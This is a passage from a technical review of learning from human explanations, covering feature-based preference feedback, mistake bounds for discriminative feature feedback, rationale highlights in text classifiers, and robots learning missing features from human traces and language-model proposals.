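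The second group found it harder to describe their preferences than the first group did, reported more frustration and took longer. The third group did not differ significantly from the first on any of these. Peng and colleagues conclude that descriptions are a natural way to give feedback. But with twelve people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The third group also had to do everything the second group did and write descriptions as well, so it would be surprising if they found the work easier.

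A more basic limit is that nobody in this study used their own preferences. Peng and colleagues gave participants each reward function, taught them to calculate a mushroom's "tastiness" from it, and asked them to answer accordingly. The participants in the flight data also received their preferences from the researchers. These tests show that people can pass on a formula, and that the learner can recover it more quickly when people mention its terms. The tests could not show whether the formula used the right features to describe what people care about. A participant who cared about freshness, for example, had no reason to say so, because freshness was not in the formula and leaving it out could not make an answer wrong.

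### "Irrelevant here" and "irrelevant in general"

The cautious swap assumes that the unmentioned features were irrelevant in this case, while the bolder method of trying every possible value assumes that they are irrelevant in general. Either assumption can be wrong, and Peng and colleagues left comparing them to later work.

Suppose a person forgets to mention a feature that affected their choice. In the example of (0, 1) and (10, 2), let the second feature be a mushroom's age in days, and let each day be as bad as 5 units of poison. The original mushrooms then score −5 and −20. Swapping their ages gives (0, 2) and (10, 1), which score −10 and −15, so the invented label is still correct. The general reading would also create pairs such as (0, 5) and (10, 1), which score −25 and −15, and it would label the worse mushroom as better. The cautious reading, which only swaps the ages, fails only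 when the forgotten feature contributed more to the choice than the mentioned one. For example, if each day were as bad as 20 units of poison, the swap would produce a false label.

Features can also interact. Suppose a forager gives mushrooms these scores, because only the red ones with spots are poisonous:

| | Plain | Spotted |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 1 | 1 |
| Red | 2 | −5 |

The forager prefers a plain green mushroom to a spotted red one and mentions the color. Swapping the spots gives a spotted green mushroom and a plain red one, and the learner records a preference for the green one, which is wrong under either reading. If both original mushrooms have spots, the cautious swap changes nothing and adds no error, but the general reading removes the spots from both and again records a false preference for green. Even then, the cautious learner can go wrong, because a weighted sum can only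 represent red as bad, so the learner will penalize plain red mushrooms too.

The learner fails in a stranger way with the football fan from the first section, who prefers a football to a basketball but has no views about the separate features of balls. If this person truthfully mentions no feature, the learner may swap the values of every feature between the two balls while keeping the label the same. It then has a preference and its exact opposite as data, so the best fit gives every feature a weight of zero. Asking about the features one at a time doesn't help, because Peng and colleagues define a feature preference as favoring one value or the other, with no option for indifference.

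Invented labels can mislead a learner even when they are correct. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a user asks for "the JetBlue flight", which happens to be expensive. The user may still prefer cheap flights when everything else is equal. If the learner swaps the prices, it records that the user would choose a cheap JetBlue flight over an expensive one from another airline. This is surely true, but fitting the two pairs together gives price a weight of zero. From the original choice alone, the learner could infer that the user likes expensive flights, so a weight of zero is an improvement, but it still misses any preference for cheap ones. A direct question about price would reveal that preference.

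### What people's silence means

The flight data show how much accuracy a learner can lose if it learns only about the features people mention. Lin and colleagues calculated that a learner given the exact values of four of the eight weights, and no information about the rest, would pick the best of three new flights 65% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Their system reached 59.1% by combining what people said with the flight they were asking for, compared with 57.8% using only the words and 52.8% using only the flight. People kept mentioning the same prominent features from round to round, but each new choice of flight carried some information about all the features, so outcome feedback can fill in what people's reasons leave out.

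People's statements about what they ignored are not reliable either. Hess and Hensher (2010), in *Using conditioning on observed choices to retrieve individual-specific attribute processing strategies*, studied 205 people in Sydney who had each chosen between driving routes sixteen times. The routes differed in five features, including tolls and running costs, and the drivers said afterwards which of these they had ignored. The weights estimated from their choices should then have been zero for the ignored features, but this was not true for any of the five. On average, drivers who said they had ignored tolls gave them 37% of the weight that other drivers did, compared with 49% for running costs and 95% for travel time in free-flowing traffic. Hess and Hensher suggest that some people had given these features less importance, or had ignored them in only some of the choices. Leaving a feature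 unmentioned should be even weaker evidence of a zero weight than saying it was ignored.

Peng and colleagues justify the inference from silence by treating the labeler as a teacher, who would have mentioned anything important. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, examine what happens when the labeler isn't teaching. In their example, a robot watches a person walk to a goal along a pavement and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, someone who just wants to reach the goal might take either route, but a teacher would walk on the grass to show that it is fine. So when the person stays on the pavement, a robot that assumes they are teaching will conclude that the grass is forbidden.

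Milli and Dragan prove that a robot does at least as badly when it mistakes an ordinary person for a teacher as when it mistakes a teacher for an ordinary person. A robot that expects ordinary behavior is by definition the best match for an ordinary person, so a robot that expects teaching can do no better with that person. If the person starts teaching the robot that expects ordinary behavior, the result can only improve or stay the same. In data from 60 people, the robot that expected ordinary behavior did slightly better even with those who had been trying to teach, though the difference was not significant.

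A learner can still draw conclusions from how people phrase things, such as whether a remark concerns only the present choice. Sumers and colleagues analyzed the advice 99 people gave to imaginary tourists who would visit one, two or four mushroom patches. For tourists visiting one patch, people mostly named a mushroom to pick. For the others, they mostly described how good or bad a feature was. A learner that took each remark at face value earned an average reward of 0.79 on future choices. Learners that always assumed the same number of patches earned 0.83 and 0.91, and one that inferred the number from the remark earned 0.94. In the mushroom study by Peng and colleagues, the question always concerned the pair at hand, so the form of the answer gave no such clue.

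### Reasons in free text and reasons from a list

Swapping features requires a list of features and the ability to change one without changing the rest. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this may be difficult for text features such as how toxic an answer is. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no such list. The labeler gives a reason such as "the cube is larger", and a language model converts it into a vector, a list of numbers that can serve as a direction. The learner splits its summary of each robot movement into a part that lies along this direction and a remainder, and trains the first part to explain the preference.

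The method has two versions, which treat the unmentioned features differently. The strict version pushes the score from those features to be equal for both movements, as if none of them had mattered in this pair. The looser version only requires them to matter less than the stated reason.

In the main test, a simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube always had the same color within a task, so color was a spurious feature. The test then reversed the colors. When there were two tasks, a model trained on comparisons alone predicted the right preference for picking up cubes 60% of the time, compared with 82% for the strict version and 63% for the looser version. An adaptation of Peng and colleagues' method reached only 62%, but it left out swapping, the step that separates a mentioned feature from an unmentioned one.

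The looser version did better when several reasons applied and the misleading feature was the background color. With the backgrounds reversed, it was right 79% and 90% of the time on two tasks, compared with 71% and 76% for the strict version and 23% and 11% for training on comparisons alone. This fits the analysis of silence above, since the strict reading works well when one feature decides every pair but does harm when unmentioned features also contribute. The strict version still reached 78% on picking up cubes when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons. However, a program with access to the true reward supplied all the reasons, so they were never mistaken.

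Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, tested what happens when information about which features matter contains errors. They used a language model to identify which of 19 measurements of a robot's surroundings were relevant to instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". When the language model made mistakes, deleting the measurements it had marked irrelevant worked poorly, but penalizing the learner for reacting to them worked well.

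Nayak and colleagues trained their simulated robot on real people's reasons, given as tags from a fixed list. At the higher of the two weights they tried for the learned reward, judges preferred the robot's paths in 23.1% of comparisons after training on preferences alone and in 66.6% with reasons added. The general penalty on large or abrupt rewards, used without reasons, again did better, at 81.8%. Combining the penalty with reasons kept the robot farthest from obstacles, which is one thing the labelers had asked for, though the penalty alone came close.

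The training method may have limited what the network could learn from the tags. A tag describes how the preferred path differs from the other one, but the network has to predict it from the preferred path alone, and an unticked tag counts as a "no". If both paths keep well clear of obstacles and the labeler ticks only "shorter path" for the preferred one, the network learns not to predict "safe clearance" for a path that has it.

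A learner can also ask about the features that someone left out. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) distinguishes how much a person values a feature from how much care they took over it while demonstrating a task. If they took little care over a feature, the demonstration is weak evidence of how much they value it, whether they value it a lot or a little. The robot describes in words the preferences it has inferred, and the person can correct them with further demonstrations. When Merker and colleagues ask people to focus on an unclear feature, their robot assumes that the answers depend on that feature alone. If it has wrongly classed another feature as irrelevant, no answer to these questions can correct the mistake.

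## Explaining labels to a classifier: error bounds and tests on unfamiliar text

In the mushroom studies, the learner had to guess what a reason implied about features left out of it. The learner doesn't need to guess if the reason is only a difference between two items. In *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018) worked out how many mistakes a learner makes with such reasons. Their learner is a classifier, a program that assigns each item a category, called its label. A label without a reason is a form of outcome feedback.

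People who explain a label often name something typical of it, such as the word "filibuster" in an article labeled politics. Dasgupta and colleagues only ask for a feature that separates the correct label from the classifier's wrong one. If the classifier calls a zebra a horse, the labeler can just mention the stripes. Stripes wouldn't identify zebras in general, since plenty of other animals have them, but they do separate zebras from horses.

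### A classifier that learns from differences

The learner sees one animal at a time. It guesses the label and names an earlier animal with that label which it considers similar ("a fish, like the salmon"). The labeler responds only if the guess is wrong, giving the correct label and a feature that the new animal has and the earlier one lacks.

The learner keeps a list of rules, and it uses the first animal it saw as a default for anything that fits no rule. A mistake changes the list in one of two ways:

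- If no rule fits the new animal and the default label is wrong, the learner adds a rule that gives the new animal's label to anything with the named feature.
- If a rule fits but its label is wrong, the learner adds a condition to that rule, so that it no longer covers anything with the named feature.

Suppose the first animal is a horse, so the default label is "mammal". The next three animals all lead to mistakes:

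| New animal | Guess | Correction | Rules afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salmon | Mammal, like the horse | Fish: lives in water | Lives in water → fish |
| Dolphin | Fish, like the salmon | Mammal: breathes air | Lives in water and doesn't breathe air → fish |
| Sparrow | Mammal, like the horse | Bird: has feathers | The fish rule; has feathers → bird |

The learner now labels cows, whales, trout and penguins correctly. It has no rule for whales, but they no longer fit the fish rule, so it gives them the default label.

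This works because the labeler's features hold for whole groups of animals. Dasgupta and colleagues assume that the labeler divides the domain into groups, here land mammals, sea mammals, fish and birds. Every group has a single label, though several groups can share one. For any two groups with different labels, some single feature separates them. The learner doesn't know the groups, but when the labeler says "breathes air" to distinguish a dolphin from a salmon, this has to be true of all sea mammals and false of all fish.

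### How many mistakes the learner can make

Let m be the number of groups. Every member of a group fits the learner's rule for that group, so no group gets a second rule. When the learner wrongly applies a rule to an animal from another group, the new condition excludes that whole group, so the same confusion can't happen again. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore derive a limit of m² mistakes. This limit doesn't depend on the number of features, because the learner only considers features the labeler has named.

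Real labelers make errors, and some animals fit no neat scheme. A lungfish, for example, is a fish that breathes air. Sabato (2022), in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*, allows up to k such exceptions and changes the algorithm slightly. A new rule now starts without any conditions, and the learner deletes a rule once it has collected m of them. A sound rule needs at most m − 1 conditions, one for each other group, so a longer rule must be the result of an exception. Each exception can spoil only one rule, and a spoiled rule can make at most m mistakes before the learner deletes it. Sabato's bound is

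mistakes ≤ m(m − 1) + mk

With four groups and two exceptions, the bound is 12 + 8 = 20 mistakes, regardless of the number of features. An earlier algorithm in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) has a bound of 78 in the same case.

Sabato's proof doesn't count the mistakes that create rules, and counting them adds at most one mistake per exception, which makes 22 here. With one group and one exception, the formula allows only one mistake, but the algorithm can make two, one on the exception and one on the next ordinary item. This small correction doesn't change how the bound grows.

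These are worst cases, and a learner can do much better. Dasgupta and colleagues ran their original algorithm on a dataset of 101 animals with seven labels and 21 features. It made 14 mistakes and produced eight rules and a default, which implies at least nine groups and a limit of at least 81 mistakes. A program acted as the labeler and chose at random among the features that separated the two animals. As a result, some of the rules are strange, such as one that labels an animal an insect if it doesn't live in water and no earlier rule covers it. Dasgupta and colleagues expect a person to choose features more sensibly.

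### What a poor set of concepts costs

The numbers m and k depend on the labeler's concepts as well as on the animals. Suppose the labeler had explained the sparrow by saying "flies" instead of "has feathers". Bats and penguins then don't fit the scheme, so two bats and a penguin would count as three exceptions and raise Sabato's bound from 12 to 24. The labeler could instead treat bats and flightless birds as separate groups and name further features to distinguish them, which gives six groups and a bound of 30. The animals and their correct labels are the same in each case, so the higher bounds come entirely from a concept that fits the task badly.

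Adding groups to cover exceptions can raise the mistake bound far more than this. Dasgupta and Sabato prove that it can turn a single group into more groups than there are features. Suppose the items cover every possible combination of 20 yes-or-no features, and all have the same label except the one with none of the features. If that item counts as an exception, one group is enough. Without exceptions, the items in each of the other groups must share a feature that the odd item lacks. Twenty of the items have exactly one feature, and no two of them have the same one, so each needs its own group. Including the odd item's group, the labeler needs 21 groups, and the bound is 420 mistakes. A better algorithm wouldn't help much in general, because Dasgupta and Sabato also prove that mistakes proportional to m² are unavoidable in the worst case.

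Referees raised related objections in the reviews that NIPS published with the original paper in 2018. Dasgupta and colleagues had used the example of a digital assistant that asks whether someone liked a movie and hears "I really like John Hurt". One referee objected that people like movies for many different reasons, so there would be many groups and m² mistakes would be too many. Another complained that the user does all the work of building the model, but accepted the paper after a reply that naming a feature is not much harder than giving a label.

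If every group has its own label, exceptions can cause fewer mistakes. Sabato gives a randomized algorithm for this case that makes at most 2m(m − 1) + 6k mistakes on average, where m is the number of groups and k the number of exceptions. With 20 groups and 50 exceptions, the bound is 1,060 mistakes, compared with 1,380 for the simpler algorithm. With four groups and two exceptions, the simpler algorithm has the better bound.

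### Labelers without groups

In *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025) drop the assumption that labelers think in groups. They start from any set of possible labelers, each defined by the labels it gives and the feature it would name for each pair of items. For every such set, they define a number d and prove that it is the smallest limit on mistakes that a learner can guarantee without choosing its guesses at random.

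In one of their examples, each item has infinitely many yes-or-no features, and the label matches one of them, but the learner isn't told which. If the learner receives only labels, an opponent who picks the items can make it wrong every time, forever. If it also receives reasons, it can guess "no" until its first mistake. The labeler then names the feature that determines the label, and the learner never makes another mistake. Here d is 1. The gain is so large because the labeler has exactly the right concept and names it the first time.

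Errors by the labeler can add many mistakes by the learner. If the labeler errs in k rounds, Bar Oz and colleagues guarantee at most (k + 1)d + k mistakes, and they construct sets of labelers for which no algorithm can do much better. For d = 12 and k = 2, the limit is 38 mistakes, and in the constructed cases a learner can't guarantee fewer than 32. When a learner receives only labels, each additional wrong label adds little more than one mistake in the long run. The constructed cases are artificial, though. In them, reasons don't help until the learner has collected d of them about the same earlier item, and if that item's label was wrong, the whole collection is useless. For labelers who do think in groups, Sabato's bound grows more slowly, since each exception adds about m mistakes and d is roughly proportional to m².

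### Highlighted words in movie reviews

All these results assume that the learner can check a named feature on any new item. When the labeler says "lives in water", the learner can already look up which animals do. A text classifier usually has no such list of features, so in most experiments the labeler highlights words instead, such as "underwhelming" in a negative review. The classifier then has to work out what to look for in other texts. Researchers call the highlighted words a rationale.

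Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, asked whether highlights help when the test texts differ from the training texts. The classifiers had to tell positive from negative reviews, a task called sentiment analysis. They learned from 1,200 IMDb movie reviews in which people had highlighted the evidence, and they saw no highlights during the tests. The study compared training on labels alone with three ways of using highlights:

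- Joint prediction. A single network predicts both the label and the highlighted words, much as Nayak and colleagues' network predicted both rewards and reason tags.
- Selected words only. One network learns to pick out the words that a person would highlight, and another predicts the label from those words without seeing the rest.
- Contrast copies. The researchers delete highlighted words from copies of a review, and the classifier learns to favor the correct label more strongly for the original than for the copies.

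They used the first two with BERT and ELECTRA, two pretrained language models that were common at the time, and the third with a much simpler classifier based on word counts. The tests covered new IMDb reviews and five other sources, among them IMDb reviews that people had edited to reverse the sentiment. The table gives the accuracy in percent:

| Model and training | IMDb | Edited IMDb | Movie-review snippets | Amazon | Tweets | Yelp |
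|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, labels only | 85.9 | 89.3 | 77.6 | 78.1 | 70.6 | 86.8 |
| BERT, joint prediction | 89.9 | 91.6 | 79.3 | 83.5 | 73.2 | 85.7 |
| BERT, selected words only | 90.4 | 87.5 | 75.6 | 92.3 | 68.6 | 91.6 |
| ELECTRA, labels only | 93.2 | 91.6 | 73.2 | 72.8 | 67.5 | 79.0 |
| ELECTRA, joint prediction | 91.8 | 93.7 | 74.0 | 75.5 | 72.5 | 84.6 |
| ELECTRA, selected words only | 93.1 | 91.5 | 77.2 | 84.2 | 66.7 | 94.7 |
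| Word counts, labels only | 75.2 | 48.3 | 49.7 | 50.9 | 49.8 | 55.7 |
| Word counts, contrast copies | 79.1 | 58.2 | 65.6 | 68.7 | 58.0 | 74.8 |

On new IMDb reviews, highlights made no clear difference to ELECTRA, while BERT gained about four points. ELECTRA benefited more on unfamiliar text. Averaged over the five other sources, its accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.1% with joint prediction and to 82.9% with selected words only. BERT's rose from 80.5% to 82.7% and 83.1%, respectively. The word-count classifier improved from 50.9%, about chance, to 65.1%. The gains varied by source. With selected words only, ELECTRA improved by almost 16 points on Yelp but got slightly worse on tweets.

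Katakkar and colleagues suggest that the highlighted vocabulary carries over to other texts. Of the words that people highlighted at least once, 78% also occur in the Yelp reviews but only 31% in the tweets, which fits the results for these two sources. However, a word also has to keep its meaning. Depending on the source, 48% to 67% of the shared words went with the same label as in the IMDb reviews, and about half would do so by chance with two labels. The lowest figure is for Amazon, where some of the largest gains occurred, so shared vocabulary can't be the whole explanation.

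With joint prediction, BERT did better when only 300 of the 1,200 reviews had highlights than when all of them did, reaching 85.3% on Amazon and 77.8% on tweets. Katakkar and colleagues suspect that this was an artifact of how the training balanced its two tasks. But *REFER* (2023) also found that task performance fell as the share of human highlights in the training data increased.

### Where highlights didn't help

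Katakkar and colleagues ran the same comparison on natural language inference, where a classifier decides whether a second sentence follows from the first or contradicts it. Highlights gave no general benefit and sometimes lowered scores. On unfamiliar sentence pairs from a broader collection of texts, ELECTRA's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100, was 86.5 after training on labels alone, 81.9 with joint prediction and 77.1 when it was given only the selected words. Joint prediction raised BERT's score by about four points on pairs that people had edited but lowered it slightly on the broader collection.

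The likely reason is that a highlighted word means less in this task. People highlighted 21% of the vocabulary at least once in the movie reviews and 80% in the sentence pairs. "Amazing" suggests a positive review almost anywhere, but "dog" supports neither answer by itself. If one sentence describes a white dog drinking on a mountainside and the other describes a dog drinking, the evidence is that the two match. A labeler can highlight "dog" in both sentences but cannot mark the relation between them.

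Highlights may even have strengthened a spurious feature, the word overlap between the two sentences. Katakkar and colleagues measured this overlap as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the pair. It averaged 0.25 when the second sentence followed from the first and 0.16 when it contradicted it. When only highlighted words were counted, the averages were 0.30 and 0.09. A learner that concentrates on highlighted words could learn to predict "follows" whenever the sentences share many words. That rule would be wrong for "the dog is asleep" and "the dog is not asleep".

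Highlights can help with this task if the learner uses them differently. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei used them to guide the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly each word influences the processing of the others. They found significant improvements on both familiar and unfamiliar pairs, as Katakkar and colleagues acknowledge.

### Whether the highlighted words cause the gain

Using highlights this way is a form of explanation regularization, which adds a training penalty for any mismatch between the words the model relies on and the highlighted words. In *ER-Test*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) evaluated this method on two tasks and six datasets. As with the movie reviews, it had little effect on familiar data but sometimes produced large gains on unfamiliar data. Using one list of relevant words for a whole task, instead of highlights for each text, also helped. They found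 that highlighting improved accuracy on unfamiliar text more than spending the same time labeling more examples.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, found little support for the natural explanation that the classifier does better on unfamiliar text because it learns to judge by the same words as people do. They trained a language model on short movie reviews, applying the penalty to the attention in its top layer. Averaged over 15 training runs, its scores on four unfamiliar sources improved by 0.2 to 2.1 points. Part of this improvement came from the highlights reducing the number of runs that generalized badly.

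They then took six measures of which words the model relied on and scored each by how well it ranked highlighted words above the others, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The score for top-layer attention, which the training had targeted, rose from 36 to 79. Of the other five scores, one rose from 59 to 65 and the rest hardly changed. The model had apparently learned to satisfy the penalty in its top layer while its lower layers processed the text much as before.

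A stricter version of the training did make the model rely on the highlighted words throughout. It held the mismatch close to its minimum and used measures of reliance that cover all the layers. The model then did worse, even on familiar text. On full-length movie reviews, its score fell from 91.0 to 89.6 with one measure and to 75.8 with another. Ferreira and colleagues used only one model and one task, but their results suggest that the gain on unfamiliar text doesn't come from relying on the highlighted words, and that relying on them too much hurts performance.

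An arbitrary restriction may not work as well as one based on the labeler's reasons. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) tested models that learn to write an explanation along with each answer. Models were less robust when trained on shuffled explanations, where each text was paired with the explanation for a different one, than when trained on the correct ones. So the content of explanations can matter, even if the model doesn't base its answers on them.

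### Newer models and written reasons

Later experiments with more models have weakened the case for highlights. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained BERT and three other small language models so that their last layer's attention matched the highlights, on 14 versions of six tasks. Highlights improved the average result in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task version, about as many as expected if they had no effect. Only ten of these improvements were consistent across repeated runs, and five of those were BERT's. Even this count is uncertain because each combination was run only three times.

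In the experiment's one direct test of distribution shift, the models had to recognize whether a sentence contains an argument about a topic such as the minimum wage. BERT improved by 1% when the test covered the same topics as the training and by 14% when the topics were new. The other three models did not improve reliably on new topics, so BERT's result, like the earlier ones, may depend as much on the model as on the highlights.

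Kamp and colleagues also compared two ways of combining several labelers' highlights on posts labeled as hate speech, offensive or normal. One kept only the words that every labeler had highlighted, and the other kept any word that at least one labeler had highlighted. The second mostly worked better, so words that only some labelers highlighted still carried useful information. A single labeler's highlights may therefore leave out evidence that another person would have marked.

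Written reasons can describe how two things are related, which highlights cannot do. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) compares language models trained on labels alone with models trained on labels and written reasons, and tests each model on a task left out of its training. The models trained with reasons did better on these new tasks, and the gain was largest for smaller models. Unlike most of the experiments with highlights, this one tested transfer to a different task, not just to new texts for the same task.

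## Teaching a robot arm a feature it lacks

Highlights and written reasons point to something a classifier can already find in the text. A robot may have no measurement of what its user cares about, so naming the feature isn't enough. Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a laptop, and the user pushes the arm aside. The robot's only features are its height above the table and the tilt of the cup. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021), the robot asks the user to teach it the missing feature before it learns anything from the push.

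### Noticing that a feature is missing

The robot relies on β, the estimate of a person's reliability that can also signal a missing feature. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, a longer version of the same work, estimate it from a push:

β ∝ 1 / (‖a‖² − ‖a*‖²)

‖a‖ is the strength of the person's push, and a* is the most efficient push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. If the two pushes are nearly equal in strength, the known features explain the person's push well and β is high.

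Suppose height is the only known feature, and the user pushes with 4 units of force sideways and 3 downwards. Then ‖a‖² is 16 + 9 = 25. The downward push alone would have changed the height just as much, so ‖a*‖² is 9 and the difference is 16. If the user had pushed sideways with only 1 unit, perhaps because of an unsteady hand, the difference would be 1 and β would be 16 times as high. When β falls below a threshold, the robot asks for a lesson.

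Bobu and Peng, in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, describe several ways this test can fail. A clumsy push can make it look as if a feature is missing. The robot may also have learned the right feature badly, in which case it needs more examples of that feature, not a new one. The known features may also happen to explain the push, which Bobu and Peng call feature confusion.

In the example, suppose the robot also measures its distance to people, and the sideways push happens to move the arm away from someone at the table. The whole push is now an efficient way to change the known features, so β is high. The robot learns to avoid the person, doesn't ask about the laptop, and may move the arm over the laptop again once that person has left.

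### Learning the feature from traces

The user teaches the feature with "feature traces". For the laptop, the user places the arm above its center, where the feature is strongest, and guides it away until the distance seems comfortable. A neural network then learns a function φ that assigns a feature value to any state s, meaning the positions of the arm and the objects. The Bradley-Terry formula, with feature values in place of rewards and β = 1, gives the probability P(s ≻ s′) that the feature is stronger in state s than in state s′. The network minimizes

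loss = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′) − λ Σ [log P(u ≻ u′) + log P(u′ ≻ u)]

The first sum covers every pair of states in the same trace, with s the earlier one, and makes the feature fall along each trace. The second sum compares the starting points of different traces, and also their end points, and pushes each pair, u and u′, toward the same value. Without it, the feature could fall from 1 to 0.5 along one trace and from 0.5 to 0 along another. The constant λ balances the two sums.

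A trace in the experiments had 31 states on average, which gives 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs. Ten traces of that length give 4,650 ordered pairs and another 90 pairs with equal values. As with the swapped mushrooms, these pairs are far from separate judgments.

The order of the states doesn't determine how quickly the feature falls. It could fall steadily over 30 centimeters, or stay high for 25 and then drop, and both curves would satisfy every ordered pair. The user also expresses a preference by choosing where to end a trace, since that sets what distance is far enough. In traces about keeping away from a person, the expert moved the arm farther when it started in front of the person's face than when it moved off to the side. The feature therefore already includes part of the preference that the weights would normally determine.

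The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero and returns to the original push. It changes only the new weight, in proportion to how much the push changed the feature over the whole path, and then plans a new path. The robot therefore attributes the entire push to the laptop. Bobu and colleagues justify this with an earlier finding that people find it easier to correct one feature at a time. However, a user who also wanted the arm lower would have to push again.

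### Traces compared with full demonstrations

Bobu and colleagues had an expert teach six features to an arm with seven joints. They compared the learned values with the true ones in 10,000 random arm positions, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough to learn height and distance to the laptop well. After traces with the laptop in various places, the robot also learned a laptop feature that worked with the laptop in a new position. It did worst on a feature that penalized passing over either of two objects and, less strongly, passing between them, learning only the feature's general shape.

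They then compared the method with a network that learned the reward directly from full demonstrations, using raw positions and the robot's existing features. In each of three tasks, the robot lacked one relevant feature. The network received up to ten demonstrations, which averaged 61 states each, about twice as many as a trace has. The reward learned from traces and pushes was closer to the true one at every amount of data, and it improved steadily as the number of traces grew. The network's reward did not improve steadily with more demonstrations.

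This measure somewhat favors traces because it uses random test positions, including many that no sensible path would visit. A good demonstration avoids such positions, while a trace about the laptop starts right above it. But the traces also led to better paths between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions, so their advantage isn't limited to places the arm should avoid.

Twelve people who didn't know the method then taught three features with ten traces each. Because of the pandemic, they dragged a simulated arm with a mouse. The features they taught were far more accurate than untrained networks and not significantly worse than an expert's in the same simulator. The next table compares rewards built on learned features with rewards learned from demonstrations:

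| Features to teach | Expert teacher | Non-expert teachers |
|---|---|---|
| One missing feature | Traces better | Traces better |
| All features, up to three | Traces better overall | No reliable difference |

The non-experts taught only the features, and an expert supplied the pushes or demonstrations that set the weights. But the competing network learned entirely from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm, so the lack of an advantage in the last cell may be partly due to the simulator. Bobu and colleagues warn that a badly learned feature can make the reward worse, and they suggest showing users the feature, or the behavior it leads to, before the robot accepts it.

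The researchers also helped the network by choosing its "raw" inputs. When it received both positions and orientations, it picked up spurious features, so they gave it only positions for some features and only orientations for others. To choose, they had to know what kind of feature the person was going to teach.

### Whether people know what is missing

Bobu and colleagues assume that someone who has just corrected the robot knows which aspect of the task they were correcting. Their study doesn't test this, because they told the participants which features to teach.

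A related experiment in *Robots That Know What to Ask* suggests that people can struggle to identify what a robot has failed to learn, even when they know what they want it to do. Twelve participants knew that the arm should keep a mug upright, stay near the table and avoid a laptop and people. The robot had learned from demonstrations that neglected one of these features. In one condition, it showed participants the path it would take before asking for new demonstrations. In 9 of 24 cases, they then reported emphasizing only features other than the neglected one. When the robot named the neglected feature, this happened in 1 of 24 cases. Someone who has just pushed the arm away from a laptop has an easier task, because they know why they pushed it.

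Showing a feature in isolation can be difficult too. If every trace moves the arm to the left, the network may learn "right side of the table" instead of "close to the laptop". The expert avoided this by moving the arm away from the laptop in several directions and starting at different heights. This works for distances, but Bobu and colleagues expect it to be harder for a feature such as slowing down near objects. A strict constraint is awkward to demonstrate with a gradual movement. For something as abstract as comfort, a person may not know where to start the trace.

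Some evidence suggests that people can tell how well they have taught. The participants who did better than average on all three features were also more confident, even before they saw what the robot had learned. But all twelve participants had a technical background, and their confidence about teaching a given feature doesn't show that they would know which feature to teach.

### Feature lists and raw inputs

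A designer could avoid the whole problem of missing features by letting the robot learn from raw inputs. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, describe the trade-off with a measure of how well a robot's description of a situation, φ_R, matches a person's, φ_H:

alignment = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ · dim(φ_R)

The matrix F is the linear map that best translates the robot's description into the person's. The sum is the total remaining error over all situations, and λ (unrelated to the λ in the loss for traces) is a penalty for each number in the robot's description.

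Suppose the person cares about the arm's height above the table and its distance to the laptop. The arm's raw inputs are 36 numbers. Height is the difference between two of them, so F can recover it exactly. Distance involves squares and a square root, which no linear formula can reproduce. The inputs still determine the distance, but the robot needs enough data to learn a more complicated function. This is consistent with the experiments. The network trained on demonstrations eventually learned a good reward when only height mattered, but it did worse than learning from traces when two or three features mattered.

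A feature list might contain only height and distance to the laptop, both measured without error. If the person also cares about the distance to other people, nothing computed from those two numbers can supply it. Bobu and colleagues conclude that the structure of a feature list is useful only if it is correct. In the results they cite, good learned features produced about a third of the error that raw inputs did, while noisy ones produced about the same error. They say that learning from raw inputs can take thousands of demonstrations per task to work across many situations.

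The measure treats the person's description as the target. If the person overlooks something, as the demonstrator in the maze overlooked the notches, the robot scores best by leaving it out too, because every extra number lowers the score. Bobu and colleagues separately suggest that a robot could teach people about features they have missed, for example by pointing out a useful tool that only the robot can see.

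### Language models that propose features

A robot can get a missing feature from a language model instead of from the user's traces. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts with a single feature, the distance to the goal. The robot fits its weights to a few human demonstrations and plans the best path under those weights. The language model, GPT-4o, receives this path, one of the demonstrations and a description of the task, and names the feature that most likely explains the difference between the two paths. It then writes code to compute that feature. The robot learns new weights and repeats the process until its path is close enough to the demonstration.

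Peng and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds, on a simulated arm and on a real mobile robot. The resulting paths matched the true rewards better than paths from several other methods. A feature written in words and code is also easier for a user to read than a network trained on traces.

The language model still has to guess the reason for a difference that could have many explanations. In the grid worlds, the missing features were ones most people would guess: a stove or lava to avoid and water to drink. Suppose a user keeps the arm away from one end of a table because a leg is loose, and a vase happens to stand there. A language model would probably name the vase, because it is the more ordinary concept. The vase would then be a spurious feature, and the robot would behave correctly only until someone moved it.

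The simulations also made it easier to know when to stop, because they compared the robot's path with the demonstration using the true features, which a robot in someone's home would not have access to. Peng and colleagues say that ideally a user would judge whether the behavior is right.

### Features that demonstrations taught poorly

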